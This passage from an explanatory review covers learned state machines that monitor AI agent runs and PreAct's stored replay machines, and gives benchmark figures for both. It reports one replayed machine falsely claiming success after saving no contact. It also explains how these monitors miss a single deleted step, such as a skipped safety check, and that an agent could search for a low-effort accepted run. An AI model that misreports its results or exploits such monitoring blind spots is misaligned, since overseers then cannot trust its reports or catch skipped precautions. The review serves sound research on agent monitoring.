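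The machines had 7 to 43 states. Cho and colleagues built them from 80% of the runs and replayed the rest. On every dataset, the machine could follow an average share of at least 0.997 of each replayed run. They also shuffled the activities within real runs to see whether the machines would reject them. The table compares the results on five datasets with those of their RPNI program.

| Dataset | States | Share of held-out runs followed | Shuffled runs accepted | RPNI: states | RPNI: share followed |
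|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 25 | 0.999 | 0.05% | 59,510 | 0.65 |
| WebArena (websites) | 25 | 1.000 | 0.02% | 382 | 1.00 |
| AgentNet (desktop) | 25 | 1.000 | 0.02% | 62,495 | 0.74 |
| tau2-bench (airline) | 18 | 1.000 | 0.0% | 6,506 | 0.84 |
| tau2-bench (telecom) | 43 | 1.000 | 0.0% | 63,897 | 0.49 |

The large machines generalised little and so handled new runs poorly. On the telecom runs, a machine with almost 64,000 states could follow only about half of an average new run. Large machines also predicted the next activity badly, because most of their states had occurred only a few times. Across five datasets, predictions from RPNI's states were worse than predictions from each activity's overall frequency, which ignores the order of activities.

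But the comparison is unfair to RPNI. The program treated every run, even a failed one, as an example of what the machine should accept. It also hit its 120-second limit on most datasets, which left trees with few merges. In JIRP, RPNI allows any merge that doesn't contradict a recorded reward, so with no rewards and no runs to reject, it could merge everything. A related algorithm, EDSM, did that here and returned a single state that accepts every run. The huge state counts are therefore weak evidence about RPNI in a reinforcement learner, where rewards rule out some merges.

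The small machines need relatively few runs because they only have to see each pair of neighbouring activities, not each complete order. If every one of $r$ transitions appears in a run with probability at least $p$, then

$$N\ge\frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{r}{\delta}$$

independent runs reveal them all with probability at least $1-\delta$. For the 51 transitions of the SWE-agent machine, with $p=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, this gives 693 runs. In the task with five subtasks, there are 25 transitions and each appears in a fifth of all orders, so 32 random demonstrations are enough. The machine then follows all 120 orders with only six states. However, it also follows 1212, because it forgets everything except the last subtask.

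Cho and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading run can pass if all its neighbouring pairs are familiar. Shuffled runs are fairly easy to reject, since shuffling a long run almost always creates some unfamiliar pair. Smaller changes are harder to detect. When the researchers deleted a single activity, the machines rejected 97% of the altered runs on SWE-agent but only 61% on the telecom dataset. This weakness matters for precautions, because a skipped safety check is a deletion of this kind. The earlier cabinet example, in which walking across the room separates the switch from the cabinet, would defeat these machines as it defeats any learner with $k=1$.

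The records also contain failed runs, so the machines describe what agents do rather than what they should do. Knowing whether a machine could follow a run was almost useless for predicting whether the run succeeded. A classifier predicted success much better from details such as how often a run visited each state and how surprising its transitions were. Given one failed and one successful run chosen at random from the telecom dataset, it ranked them correctly about 94% of the time. Cho and colleagues use their machines for such predictions and for monitoring. They did not train an agent to pursue the runs that a machine accepts, so their results don't show what would happen if an agent searched for the accepted run that takes the least effort.

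### Falling back on a more capable agent

A false rejection does less harm if something else can finish the task. PreAct, which Li designed for agents that operate software through the screen, stores each successful run as a small state machine. For example, one machine adds a contact to a phone's address book. Each state describes what the screen should show, and each transition contains a tap or some typing. The name and number are parameters, so the same machine works for other contacts, but it generalises little beyond that. If the screen doesn't match the current state's description, the full agent takes over from there.

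In Li's web tests, replaying a stored machine was 8.5 to 13 times faster than solving the task again and needed no language model calls at individual steps. On 15 phone tasks, the average number solved over three repetitions of the experiment rose from 9.33 on the first attempt to 10.67 on the second.

Even such narrow machines make false acceptances. One of them filled in the contact form, pressed "Save" and reported success, but the phone had stored no contact. PreAct therefore tests each new machine before keeping it. It resets the environment, replays the machine and has an independent evaluator check whether the task is done. The table gives the average change in the number of tasks solved between the first and second attempts.

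| Platform | Tasks | With the test | Without the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 15 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Desktop | 6 | +0.2 | −2.4 |
| Website | 12 | −4.0 | −5.75 |

The test improved results by between 1.75 and 2.6 tasks on all three platforms. It rejected about 83% of the machines on the website, where many tasks require information from pages that change. At first, PreAct had no fallback when the test rejected a machine. Once Li let the full agent solve the task from scratch, the drop shrank from 4 tasks to 1. That is about the same drop as for a system that replays recorded actions without checking the screen and calls the agent when the replay fails.

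Testing also takes time, adding 162% to the duration of the original run on the phone and 217% on the desktop. One replay can't save more than the duration of one run, so on these figures a task has to recur at least twice on the phone and three times on the desktop before the agent saves any time overall. This conflicts with Li's statement that the agent recovers the testing time the first time a task recurs.

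The stored machines did not help with new tasks. With machines from six desktop tasks, the agent solved 55.6% of 30 other tasks on average, compared with about 67% without them. It sometimes picked a machine for a similar-sounding task and wasted steps on it before the full agent took over. The comparison is rough because the 67% comes from a single run.

PreAct also requires that tasks be safe to repeat. Its benchmarks reset the phone or computer before each test, but an agent that tests a machine for sending a payment would send the payment twice. Li suggests using a sandbox or checking the final state without repeating the actions, and leaves both to future work.
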